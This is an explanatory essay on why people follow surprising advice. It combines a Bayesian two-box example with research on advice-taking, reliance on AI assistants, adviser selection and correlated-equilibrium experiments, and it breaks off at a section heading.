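# Why people follow surprising advice from a trusted source when they see no benefit

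## What counts as following surprising advice with no apparent benefit?

Advice-taking means using another party's opinion or recommendation to make a decision. Psychologists and management researchers mostly study it with questions such as the distance between two cities, where a second opinion is clearly useful but people tend to give it too little weight. In a less familiar case, someone follows advice that differs from the view they have already formed, even though they see nothing to gain by doing so. They may have sensible reasons, or they may just want to avoid embarrassment.

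Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, define advice broadly, as any opinion or information that an adviser shares with a decision-maker about a specific decision. The decision-maker still makes the choice and bears the result. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, an article from 2018, argues that most experiments on "advice" involve none in the strict sense, because nobody offered the opinion in order to help. An unexplained instruction from someone who means to help is rather different from a stranger's guess.

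### Two boxes

A decision-maker may take one of two boxes. Box L shows $1.00, and box R shows $0.95 but might also hold something hidden. A trusted adviser says "take R" without giving a reason, and the decision-maker takes R.

Advice is surprising if the decision-maker, before hearing it, thought the recommended option unlikely to be the best choice. The example needs a slightly stronger condition, because someone can think R is probably the worse box and still choose it without advice. If they give R a 1 percent chance of hiding $100, for instance, R is worth $1.95 to them on average. So suppose that the decision-maker initially values R's possible hidden contents at less than five cents on average, and would have taken L without the advice.

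Jaquiery (2021), in *Exploring Social Metacognition*, counts advice as taken to the extent that it moves a person's decision toward the advice and away from what they would otherwise have decided. Someone who always picks the right-hand box hasn't taken advice when an adviser recommends that box. To tell the difference, an experimenter needs either a first judgement from the same person or a comparison group that had no adviser.

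An apparent benefit is a gain that the decision-maker can see without relying on the adviser's word. In this example there is none, and an onlooker who does not trust the adviser sees only a five-cent loss. Following the advice can still have an expected benefit. Suppose the decision-maker first thinks R has a 2 percent chance of containing an extra dollar, which makes it worth 97 cents on average. If the recommendation raises that chance to 10 percent, R is worth $1.05 on average and becomes the better box. The break-even point is 5 percent. How far a bare "take R" should raise the probability is a matter for Bayesian calculation, but the example allows it to rise above 5 percent.

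### Trust, compliance and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Researchers who use this model divide the grounds for trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Jaquiery treats an adviser's ability as the limit on how good their advice can be, and their benevolence and integrity as determining how close the advice comes to that limit.

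For the boxes, we need to consider only two grounds for trust, competence and goodwill. A competent adviser knows, or can guess well, what R holds. A well-meaning one wants the decision-maker to leave with more. Trust here means willingness to rely on an adviser because one believes the adviser is competent, well-meaning, or both. An adviser who has looked inside R but gets to keep whichever box remains has competence without goodwill, while a loyal friend who is guessing has goodwill without competence. Neither gives much reason to expect a hidden dollar, though many people would readily call the friend "trusted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry notes that trust generally has three parts: one person trusts another to do some particular thing. Someone who trusts a doctor on medicine may therefore have no reason to trust the doctor's advice about boxes.

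Philosophers usually want trust to be more than reliance. On Annette Baier's view, which the entry sets out, only someone we trusted can betray us, whereas an alarm clock we rely on can only disappoint us when it fails. Using the thinner notion above does not require settling this dispute, so it applies to a person, a robot or a chatbot.

Compliance means doing what the adviser advised or asked, for any reason, even without believing the advice. Reliance more narrowly means letting the advice settle or shift the decision because one expects it to be right. Usage varies, however. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for instance, takes reliance to concern whether people act on advice, which would include someone who takes R reluctantly.

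The looser usage is a problem because people's behaviour doesn't always match their beliefs. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful AI assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice on 61 percent of the final trials. Some of them may have expected it to be right on those particular trials, but the figure alone doesn't distinguish them from people who followed it for some other reason.

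*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions are easy to apply, but they depend on how the choice turned out. If R turns out to hold only 95 cents, the decision-maker has accepted incorrect advice, even if the adviser had been right the previous fifty times. A better standard for a single choice is whether the decision-maker would have done better by relying on their own judgement or the available evidence.

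Stakes are how much the decision-maker stands to gain or lose from a choice. They matter to the definition of trust as well as to behaviour, since Mayer and his co-authors hold that being vulnerable implies having something important to lose. They say people can cooperate without trust when nothing that matters is at risk. On their account, giving up five cents on an adviser's word may show hardly any trust, unlike giving up $500.

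### The adviser experiment

In the standard laboratory method, called the judge–advisor system, a participant answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, used a numerical version in which participants estimated the average of 100 hidden numbers after seeing five of them. Their advisers had seen twenty. Participants could then revise their estimates, and a final estimate within 10 percent of the true average earned a ticket in a $5 lottery.

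The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which a participant's first estimate is 150, the advice is 163 and the final estimate is 155. The participant moved 5 of a possible 13 units toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.38. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The final estimate is thus a weighted average, with 0.38 on the advice and 0.62 on the participant's first estimate.

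*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found an average weight of 0.39 across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. That is below 0.5, the appropriate weight when two estimates are independent and equally good. The average was 0.48 when descriptions of the adviser suggested high-quality advice and 0.32 when they suggested low-quality advice. People therefore move partway toward an adviser's estimate even when they have reason to think the advice is poor.

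The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. If the participant in the example had reacted against the advice and dropped to 145, the formula would give −0.38. Researchers normally recode negative values as 0, the same score as for someone who didn't change their estimate. Bailey and colleagues point out that this recoding biases averages toward showing that people take advice. An average can also hide what individuals do. A mean of 0.38 could come from 100 people who each moved 38 percent of the way to the advice, or from 38 who adopted it fully and 62 who ignored it. For that reason, Himmelstein and Budescu's model treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses.

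None of this applies directly to the boxes, because people can't move part of the way from L to R. For choices between two options, researchers count how often people who first disagreed with the adviser switch to the adviser's option. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction and describes its use in research on AI advice. Researchers in that field have also borrowed the whole three-step method. For example, in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a two-way prediction, saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. They also rated their confidence both times, and these ratings can show a shift too small to change the choice.

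Another of Haran and Weisel's experiments shows that switching to an adviser's answer can partly reflect how the adviser behaved in an unrelated task. Each participant first learned what their adviser had done in a money game. The adviser had held ten points and had sent the participant either all of them or only one, knowing that the participant would later decide how much to send back. Participants then saw a two-coloured grid for one second and judged which colour filled more cells, while their advisers had seen it for eight seconds. When the advice differed from their first choice, participants switched 62.5 percent of the time if the adviser had sent all ten points and 37.6 percent of the time if the adviser had sent only one.

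In the numerical version, participants gave more weight to the generous advisers' advice, even though they did not consider those advisers significantly more accurate. They credited them with 5.03 accurate answers out of eight, against 4.70 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later study, which used a workplace scenario, found evidence that both perceived competence and a wish to reciprocate played a part. Switching to an adviser's answer is therefore good evidence that the advice influenced someone, but much weaker evidence of what that person believed.

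Asking people for their own estimate before they hear the advice also affects how closely they follow it. Kämmer and colleagues report several experiments in which participants who had made no estimate of their own ended up closer to the adviser's than those who had. Asking "L or R?" before the adviser speaks would confirm that the advice was surprising, but it would probably also make people more inclined to stay with L. In addition, the adviser in the typical experiment is an anonymous stranger whom the participant has never dealt with before and won't deal with again, so most of these experiments don't include a trusted adviser like the one in the two-box example.

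### A rule for the choice

A simple decision rule puts the possible motives on one scale. The decision-maker follows the advice if

$$G + Q + S > C$$

where *G* is the expected gain from whatever the advice leads the decision-maker to think R may hold, *Q* is the value of satisfying curiosity, *S* is the social cost of refusing, and *C* is the cost of following. In the example *C* is five cents, the amount by which L visibly beats R. It could be higher for someone who dislikes being told what to do; Jaquiery cites researchers who think that people may experience taking advice as a loss of autonomy. All four quantities are what the decision-maker takes them to be at the moment of choosing, so *G* can be large when R is in fact empty apart from its 95 cents.

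People also make mistakes when they choose. They misread the labels, lose interest or reach for the wrong box, and these mistakes can decide more choices when the options differ little. The rule therefore describes which option a person leans toward, and some people will choose a different one.

Now take five imaginary people who all choose R, with amounts in cents:

| Decision-maker | Expected gain | Curiosity | Social cost of refusing | Total | Cost of following | Choice |
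|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | R |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5 | R |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 | R |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | R |
| Edith | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | R, by mistake |

Anna thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden dollar. Ben expects to find nothing but wants to look. Carla would find it awkward to reject the adviser's recommendation. Dev has no single sufficient reason, and Edith was not paying attention. All five comply with the advice, but only Anna clearly relies on it. An experimenter who records only their choices cannot tell them apart.

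The possible explanations concern different parts of the rule. Anna's case is rational deference if her belief is well founded, because the adviser probably knows something and it is sensible to act on that. If she is wrong about the adviser's skill, her calculation is the same but starts from a false premise. Coordination matters when the value of R depends on what other people choose. If everyone hears the recommendation, R can be the best choice for each person who expects the rest to follow it. Social pressure makes refusing less attractive, and in a laboratory it may take the form of a demand effect, in which participants guess that the experimenter wants them to take R. Curiosity makes people willing to give something up to look inside. Finally, the stakes may be so small that a passing whim or a slip is enough.

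To tell these reasons apart, an experimenter has to change one term and see whether the choice changes. The experimenter can remove Ben's reason by showing everyone the contents of both boxes afterwards, whichever they take, and Carla's by letting people choose in private, with no way for the adviser to find out. Few such changes affect only one term. Widening the visible gap from five cents to five dollars raises the cost of following the advice, but participants may also infer that a trusted adviser who still says "take R" knows of a much larger hidden prize. Telling participants that the adviser has never seen inside R removes most of Anna's expected gain but also gives Carla a polite excuse to refuse.

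## When does it make sense to follow advice that seems wrong, and do people follow it then?

Anna took R because the advice led her to believe there was a 10 percent chance of a hidden dollar. Whether that was reasonable depends on how likely the dollar was beforehand and how good the adviser is.

Suppose a decision-maker initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that R has a hidden extra dollar. Taking R would either gain them 95 cents or lose them 5 cents, so they would break even if the chance were 5 percent, as before.

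Suppose also that the adviser is right 95 percent of the time. They recommend R in 95 percent of the cases where it hides a dollar, and L in 95 percent of the cases where it doesn't. Now imagine 10,000 such pairs of boxes. R hides a dollar in 100 of them, and the adviser recommends R in 95 of those. In the other 9,900 the adviser wrongly recommends R 495 times. So 95 of the 590 recommendations of R are correct, or about 16 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

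$$P(\text{dollar} \mid \text{"take R"}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

An adviser who is right 95 percent of the time is therefore probably wrong on this occasion, but following the advice still makes sense because R is now worth about $1.11 on average. It would make sense to follow any adviser who is right more than about 84 percent of the time.

This depends heavily on the possible loss being small. If R shows only $0.50 and the possible extra is still one dollar, the decision-maker could gain or lose 50 cents. The break-even point rises to 50 percent, so a 16 percent chance is far too low. The adviser would have to be right more than 99 percent of the time for "take R" to be worth following.

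### Doubts about the adviser

So far the decision-maker has known exactly how good the adviser is, which is rarely the case. Suppose instead that they are 80 percent sure that the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, and think there is a 20 percent chance that the advice is no better than a coin toss. In 10,000 cases we would expect:

| Adviser | Cases | Recommendations of R | R really hides a dollar |
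|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 8,000 | 472 | 76 |
| Coin toss | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,472 | 86 |

A skilled adviser seldom recommends R, because R seldom hides a dollar, while an adviser who tosses a coin recommends it half the time. Hearing "take R" therefore lowers the chance that the adviser is skilled from 80 percent to 32 percent (472 out of 1,472). The chance that R hides a dollar is then 5.8 percent (86 out of 1,472). Following the advice still earns more on average than taking L, but by less than a cent, and someone who initially put the chance that the adviser was skilled below about 75 percent would do better taking L.

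For a claim this unlikely, doubt about whether the adviser is skilled matters more than exactly how accurate a skilled adviser is. Even if a skilled adviser never made a mistake, the 20 percent chance that the advice is just a coin toss would keep the probability of a hidden dollar down to about 8 percent. The decision-maker can learn more about the adviser by opening R. If they find a dollar, their trust in the adviser should rise to 88 percent, and if they find nothing, it should drop to 29 percent. The drop after finding nothing is small because most of the loss of trust should already have happened when the adviser made such an unlikely claim.

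The calculation also depends on what a bad adviser would have said. A coin tosser often gives surprising advice, and so does an adviser who profits when people leave L behind. But some bad advisers merely repeat what everybody already thinks, so surprising advice can be a reason to trust someone more. Such an adviser might point to the box with the larger number on it and say "take R" only 2 percent of the time, by accident. If the 20 percent doubt is about this kind of adviser, hearing "take R" raises the chance that the adviser is skilled from 80 to 92 percent, and the chance of a hidden dollar comes to 15 percent.

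### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Some philosophers think that weighing the advice against one's own view in this way misunderstands what an authority is for. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone has legitimate authority over us when we would comply better with the reasons that already apply to us by following their directives than by trying to act on those reasons ourselves. He thought the directive should then replace our own reasons rather than be added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

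The main argument for replacement applies when an adviser is right more often than you are. If you override them whenever your own reasons seem strong enough, you will do worse than if you always followed them, unless you are good at telling when they are wrong. You might also count the same reason twice. The adviser can see that R shows five cents less than L, and if they have already taken that into account, it isn't a further reason against their recommendation.

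This seems to conflict with the 16 percent figure, which the decision-maker reached by combining the advice with their own initial 1 percent. The conflict arises partly because "right 95 percent of the time" can mean two things. The calculation above treats the adviser as something like a detector, with a 5 percent rate of false alarms whatever the background odds. But an adviser might already know that hidden dollars are rare and recommend R only when very sure, so that 95 percent of their recommendations of R are correct. The decision-maker should then believe there is a 95 percent chance of a hidden dollar, without applying the 1 percent again. Replacing one's own reasons with the advice makes sense when the adviser has already weighed everything the decision-maker knows and is reliable on that particular kind of case.

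Critics, notably the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, object that this leaves people defenceless against outrageous claims. If the authority's word has replaced all my reasons on some subject, I have no way to notice when the authority says something absurd. Yet absurd advice seems to be exactly what should make me ask whether this person is an authority at all.

Raz offered a partial answer by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds a long column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, that is a clear mistake, and we can spot it without redoing the sum. An answer that is wrong by several thousand is a large mistake, but it may look normal. On this view, we can reject clear mistakes without checking everything ourselves. "Take R" would be a clear mistake if both boxes were made of glass and we could see that R held only 95 cents, but it isn't one when the boxes are closed.

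I think the critics are right that a person's own reasons must keep some role. The fall from 80 to 32 percent shows that these reasons bear on whether the adviser deserves deference. How much they matter varies, though, and mildly surprising advice from someone with a long record should hardly reopen that question.

### Do people question the adviser?

In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova ran a laboratory experiment that closely resembles the two boxes with an uncertain adviser. Participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, of which either six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser recommended a colour. Participants knew that the adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and that a defective adviser was right only half the time.

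Suppose the jar holds seven green balls and the adviser says "blue". By Bayes' rule, the chance of blue rises from 30 to 56 percent, so the participant should follow the advice. But the chance that the adviser is perfect should fall from 50 to 38 percent. With six green balls, the chance of blue rises to 67 percent and the chance that the adviser is perfect falls to 44 percent.

Participants tended to follow the advice, and did so more often when the adviser recommended the more likely colour. But about half of the 99 people who answered questions about the adviser's quality gave the same answer whichever colour it had recommended. With seven green balls, average trust was only 4.8 percentage points higher after the adviser recommended green than after it recommended blue. It should have been about 21 points higher. With six green balls, there was no significant difference.

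Participants did not revise their trust in the adviser, but this did not hurt their first guess, because following the advice was right anyway. It mattered on the next guess, for which they could buy more advice from the same adviser. In the seven-green jar, participants who had just heard "blue" should have stopped listening to the adviser and guessed green. Instead, they bought advice as often as they did after hearing "green", and followed it at the same rate.

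The same error in the two-box example would leave the decision-maker 80 percent sure of the adviser, and they would put the chance of a hidden dollar at 13 percent instead of 5.8 percent. They would take R either way. But if R showed 90 cents, the break-even chance would be 10 percent, and they would take R when they should take L.

The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on guesses, because participants earned nothing for accurate answers about the adviser. They also had no opinion of their own to defend, because the experimenters told them the odds and the "surprising" colour was just the less common one.

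### Advice far from one's own view

Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that people who had already formed their own opinion gave it more weight than the adviser's. They gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion, and more knowledgeable people discounted it more. The advice still made their answers more accurate, though less than it could have.

Giving less weight to advice that is far from your own estimate could be a sensible response to doubt about the adviser. If someone is fairly confident that a bridge opened around 1930 and the adviser says 1850, one of them has made a serious mistake, and it may well be the adviser. But this reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain why people prefer their own estimates. In *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, Jaquiery points out that people can combine estimates accurately when none of them is their own.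 Jaquiery also describes an experiment in which Jack Soll and Albert Mannes secretly swapped the labels on some questions, so that participants saw their own first estimate marked as advice and the advice marked as their estimate. Participants gave more weight to the adviser's number, which was labelled as their own.

Later work has complicated the finding about distance. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, consistently found that people gave little weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it, and more weight to advice in between. Near advice can still make people more confident, so a low weight doesn't mean that they ignored it. *Der Einfluss des Abstands zwischen Initialschätzung und Ratschlag auf die Ratschlagsnutzung*, a German doctoral thesis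 on the same question, reports that the pattern did not depend on how competent the adviser was. This fits poorly with the Bayesian explanation, since a large disagreement with a very competent adviser should more often lead people to doubt themselves.

People can also change their estimate a lot while giving advice little weight. If the advice is 10 years from the decision-maker's estimate and gets a weight of 0.4, they move four years. If it is 50 years away and gets a weight of 0.2, they move ten. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* describes far advice moving people further than near advice did, despite receiving less weight.

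Jaquiery tested how distance interacts with trust in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the thesis. Participants estimated dates by placing a marker 11 years wide on a timeline, saw an adviser's marker, and could then move their own. The instructions said that one of the two advisers would give the best advice they could, and that the other "might sometimes try to direct" participants away from the right answer. The computer generated both advisers' advice in the same way, so only the label differed.

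When the honest adviser gave advice that participants rated honest, they moved about 0.94 of a year further for each extra year between their first estimate and the advice. They discounted distant advice mainly when it came from the adviser who might mislead them. Even when they rated the advice honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.67 if it came from the honest adviser and 0.48 if it came from the other.

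Only 17 people remained in that analysis, although it replicated an earlier study of the same design. A follow-up with 46 people used two groups of advisers instead of two individuals and found a smaller gap, 0.55 against 0.44. Both experiments excluded anyone who kept their first answer on more than 90 percent of trials, which removed people who almost always ignored the advice. The questions were also hard. In the smaller experiment, first estimates were wrong by 19 years on average and the advice by about eight, so participants had good reason to defer. The difference between the two labels is therefore more informative than the high overall weights.

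### When an AI system contradicts a confident view

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to a source when they don't know how it works. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

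The AI assistant had the largest effect when it contradicted people who seemed almost certain. When it disagreed, participants who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10 percent or less raised their average estimate from 2.5 to 31.8 percent, and those at 90 percent or more lowered theirs from 97.6 to 77.6 percent. Participants who leaned only slightly against the recommendation moved by about eight points. Those who were nearly certain hardly moved when the assistant agreed with them.

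We can compare these changes with Bayes' rule, because the researchers told half of the participants how accurate the assistant was. It said "over 21" for 83 percent of the people who were over 21 and for 30 percent of those who weren't. Someone who really believed there was a 2.5 percent chance that a person was over 21 should have raised their estimate to about 7 percent, not 32. Someone at 45 percent should have raised it to about 69 percent, three times the change that participants made. Participants who received these figures updated in much the same way as those who didn't.

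People appear to react too much to very surprising advice and too little to mildly surprising advice. However, an answer of 2.5 percent was probably not a careful estimate. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50 percent only 62 percent of the time, which suggests that many of their near-certain answers were overconfident. Changing those answers a lot may therefore have been a reasonable correction. Participants were right 66 percent of the time after revising, while the assistant alone was right 76 percent of the time. Most participants would have done better by always agreeing with the assistant.

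In one of the models that fitted the data well, people find the nearest belief that agrees with the recommendation and move part of the way towards it. For someone at 2.5 percent who hears "more likely over 21", that belief is about 50 percent. This would explain why participants who were nearly certain moved so far and yet, on average, stayed on their own side of 50 percent. These results are hard to compare with the research on distance because "more likely over 21" is not a number, so there is no obvious way to calculate the weight of advice.

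Whether people act differently when their beliefs change depends on the payoffs. Someone whose estimate of the chance of a hidden dollar rose from 2.5 to 32 percent would take R if it showed 95 cents, but not if it showed 50. There is little sign that participants trusted the assistant less after it contradicted them. Kovach and colleagues tested whether participants made smaller revisions in the round after advice that seemed wrong, and found effects close to zero once they controlled for other factors.

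### Choosing advisers who agree

A person who can choose between advisers may avoid surprising advice. In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) gave 272 British university students 11 questions on economics and showed them answers from two computerised advisers. The "expert" usually gave the answer that academic economists agreed on, and was right 85 percent of the time in most sessions. The "charlatan" always gave the answer most popular with laypeople in a pilot study, which was right for six of the 11 questions. Students then picked one adviser to answer all the questions for them, without knowing which was which.

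Only 15 percent picked the expert. In a second experiment, the researchers explained exactly how each adviser chose its answers, and 28 percent picked the expert. These students had enough information to work out that the adviser who disagreed with them more often was probably the better one. A typical student got fewer than half of the questions right, and could expect to share about 63 percent of their answers with the charlatan but only about 43 percent with the expert. Surprising advice is evidence of skill when bad advisers give popular answers, as with the two-box adviser who points to the larger number.

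The students then received feedback on each question and could switch advisers. By the end, about half were still with the charlatan.

The same economists, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, tried a simpler version with 600 people from England and Wales (*'Identify the Expert'*, 2023). This time there were ten questions with two possible answers each, and the expert was always right. Only 32.5 percent of participants identified the expert, although choosing at random would have worked half the time. Telling a second group how many questions they had answered correctly raised the share to 42 percent. That information was enough to identify the expert with certainty, unless both advisers had agreed with the participant equally often. Someone with four correct answers, for instance, must have agreed with the expert exactly four times. Even excluding the ties, only 45.6 percent of this group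 identified the expert.

Overconfidence partly explains why participants chose the wrong adviser. On one question, they were on average more than 80 percent confident, although fewer than 30 percent of them were right. If you believe you know the answers, it is rational to choose the adviser who shares them. A Bayesian model that used each person's stated confidence picked the expert for only 28.5 percent of the first group. But overconfidence can't explain why people chose wrongly when their score was enough to identify the expert. Pride doesn't seem to be the main explanation either, since a third group judged the advisers by someone else's answers and score, and only 34 percent of them found the expert. Most participants seem to have simply picked whoever agreed more often with the answers in front of them.

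Agreement mattered a lot here, though it barely affected trust in the experiment with coloured balls. In the economics experiment, people gave opinions they already held on ten or more questions and then compared two advisers. A single "green" from a machine that might be broken gives a much weaker impression of competence.

### Refusing advice that is known to be good

All of these participants had to judge whether the advice was good. *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018) removed that uncertainty. Its 1,503 online participants guessed a series of coin tosses and answered ten questions from a visual intelligence test, and their scores determined their chance of winning a $0.50 bonus. Each participant then learned how switching to another participant's answers would change that chance, and chose whether to switch.

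About 25 percent of the time, people turned down answers that would have improved their chances. They did so more often when the other person had done better because of skill rather than luck. Paying that person $100 instead of $0.50 made participants 5.5 percentage points less likely to accept, even though the payment cost participants nothing. People were more willing to accept when the improvement was larger. Those who scored high on a measure of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because of the effort already put into it, were less willing.

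Participants almost never made the opposite mistake. They accepted less than 3 percent of the switches that would have lowered their chance of winning. Their situation differs somewhat from that of someone deciding whether to take R, because the other person's answers could not contain a hidden benefit. Still, the result suggests that people rarely accept a visible loss on another person's word when they have no reason to think that person knows something they don't.

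People therefore don't follow surprising advice by default. They readily did so when they had only stated odds to go on, or when the question was hard and they believed the adviser was honest. When they had their own opinions, they tended to discount advice that was far from them or choose an adviser who agreed with them, and a sizeable minority refused help even when they could see that it would benefit them. If most people in an experiment take R, a general willingness to follow advice is a poor explanation.

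## Why follow a recommendation in a game when another choice looks better?

All the advice discussed so far was useful only if the adviser knew something the listener didn't. But when the result depends on what other people choose, a recommendation can be worth following even without such knowledge.

Suppose the boxes are now made of glass, and two people each pick one without talking to each other. If both pick L, they get $1.00 each. If both pick R, they get $0.95 each. If they pick different boxes, they get nothing. Without advice, both would probably pick L. Then an adviser tells them, while they are together, to take R. Someone who thinks the other person will take R with probability *p* expects 95*p* cents from R and 100(1 − *p*) cents from L, so R is the better choice if *p* is above about 51 percent. Neither person learns anything about the boxes from the advice, and it is worth following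 only because the other person may follow it too.

Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Both players picking R is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both picking L. Standard theory predicts that the players will ignore the adviser, because both can see that they would each do better if they both picked L.

### Advice that is worse for everyone

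Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, had pairs of students play a game in which each earned 6 points if both chose *a*, 5 if both chose *b*, 4 if both chose *c*, and nothing if their choices differed. A point was worth 50 cents. Without advice, all 20 students chose *a* in the first round. When the experimenter advised *b*, 9 of 18 chose it. In two earlier experiments that Kuang and colleagues cite, 48 and 31 percent of players followed similar advice.

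The advice did not help these students. If half of them choose *a* and half choose *b*, random pairs earn an average of 2.75 points each, instead of the 6 they would earn without an adviser. Following the advice also wasn't the best response to what the others did, since *b* is the better choice only if more than about 55 percent of the other players choose it. However, the instructions gave students some encouragement to follow the advice by pointing out that if they believed the other player would follow it, they could earn points only by following it too.

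Another version added a third player, who made no choice but earned 5 points if the other two both chose *b*. Even without advice, this led 61 percent to choose *b*, perhaps out of fairness. The share was 63 percent when the third player recommended *b* and 81 percent when the recommendation came from a student with nothing to gain. These groups had only 18 to 32 players, and the differences were barely significant in one-tailed tests.

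Everyone knew the payoffs, including those for *b*, and they did not depend on the adviser's motive. But the motive could change what players expected each other to do, and some players may have resented advice that served the adviser.

### Chicken and correlated equilibrium

An adviser can sometimes achieve more by telling each player something different in private. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must yield or dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs, with yours first:

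| | Other driver yields | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| You dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with a probability of 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part. If the mediator tells you to yield, the other driver is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". Assuming they obey, you expect (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from daring, so you do better by obeying too. If the mediator tells you to dare, the other driver must have heard "yield", so obeying gets you 7 instead of 6.

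"Yield" may still look like bad advice, because a driver who expects the other to yield would rather dare and get 7. The recommendation is worth following because of what it implies about the other driver's instructions.

This is a correlated equilibrium: a way of drawing recommendations, known to all players, such that nobody can gain on average by departing from their own recommendation if the others follow theirs. Let $p_{jk}$ be the probability that the mediator recommends *j* to you and *k* to the other player, and let $h(j,k)$ be your payoff from those choices. For every recommendation *j* and every alternative *q*, it must be true that

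$$\sum_k p_{jk}\,[h(j,k) - h(q,k)] \geq 0$$

and likewise for the other player. When you hear "yield", the sum is ⅓(6 − 7) + ⅓(2 − 0) = ⅓, so the condition holds.

With this mediator, the drivers average 5 points each. Without one, their only symmetric equilibrium is for each to yield at random with a probability of two-thirds, which earns them an average of about 4.67 each.

Some recommendations would make both players better off on average, but a player told to follow one can still do better by ignoring it. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a mediator tossed a coin to decide who defects alone, and both players obeyed, each would average 3. But the player told to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting. Trusting the mediator doesn't change this,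 because the player can already infer that the other was told to defect, and the mediator knows nothing more.

Even in Chicken, following a recommendation requires some trust in the other driver. Someone told to dare should do so only if they think the other is more than two-thirds likely to yield.

### Do people obey only when it pays?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this with 192 people, mostly students, who played 40 rounds of Chicken with changing partners. In their version both players got 7 if both yielded, a lone darer got 9 and the yielder 3, and a crash gave both nothing. Players received private recommendations in 20 of the rounds, and knew how often the computer would draw each pair of recommendations. The researchers used four different sets:

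| What the computer recommended | Does obeying pay if the other obeys? | Average payoff if both obey | How often players followed | Match expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except a crash, equally often | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| One dares and one yields | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| One dares and one yields, but both dare a fifth of the time | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| Both yield four-fifths of the time, otherwise one dares | No | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

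The last column shows how often players would have matched the computer's recommendations if they had ignored them and yielded 60 percent of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium without a mediator.

If both players always obeyed the recommendations in the bottom row, they would earn more than under any of the others. But a player told to yield could expect 8 points from daring and only about 6.6 from yielding, if the other player obeyed. The share who followed was 60 percent, hardly more than chance, and it fell to 51 percent in the last five rounds. Among players who received the recommendations in the top row, it rose to 76 percent. Duffy and Feltovich included the bottom row's recommendations partly to check for a demand effect, since a strong wish to please the experimenter should have kept people obeying.

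Players also mostly ignored the recommendations that sometimes told both to dare, although obeying was a player's best choice if their partner obeyed too. To obey, they would have had to believe that their partner would follow a plan that left both with less than the 5.4 they would average without a mediator. Half of the students in the experiment by Kuang and colleagues followed a plan that was worse for everyone, but they had heard a single shared message and an explanation of why following it might help. These players had to work out why obeying might help from a list of probabilities.

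The recommendations affected choices much more than earnings. Players who received the recommendations in the top row averaged 5.44 points, compared with 5.39 for all players in the rounds without recommendations.

A major reason people reject recommendations seems to be doubt that the other player will follow theirs. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that people playing a similar game followed private recommendations roughly 80 percent of the time. They did so more often when they played against robots that always obeyed, even when another person received the robot's earnings. People who refused because they disliked their partner earning more should have kept refusing in that case. The increase suggests that they had mainly been unsure whether their human partners would obey.

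### Being told to take the worse share

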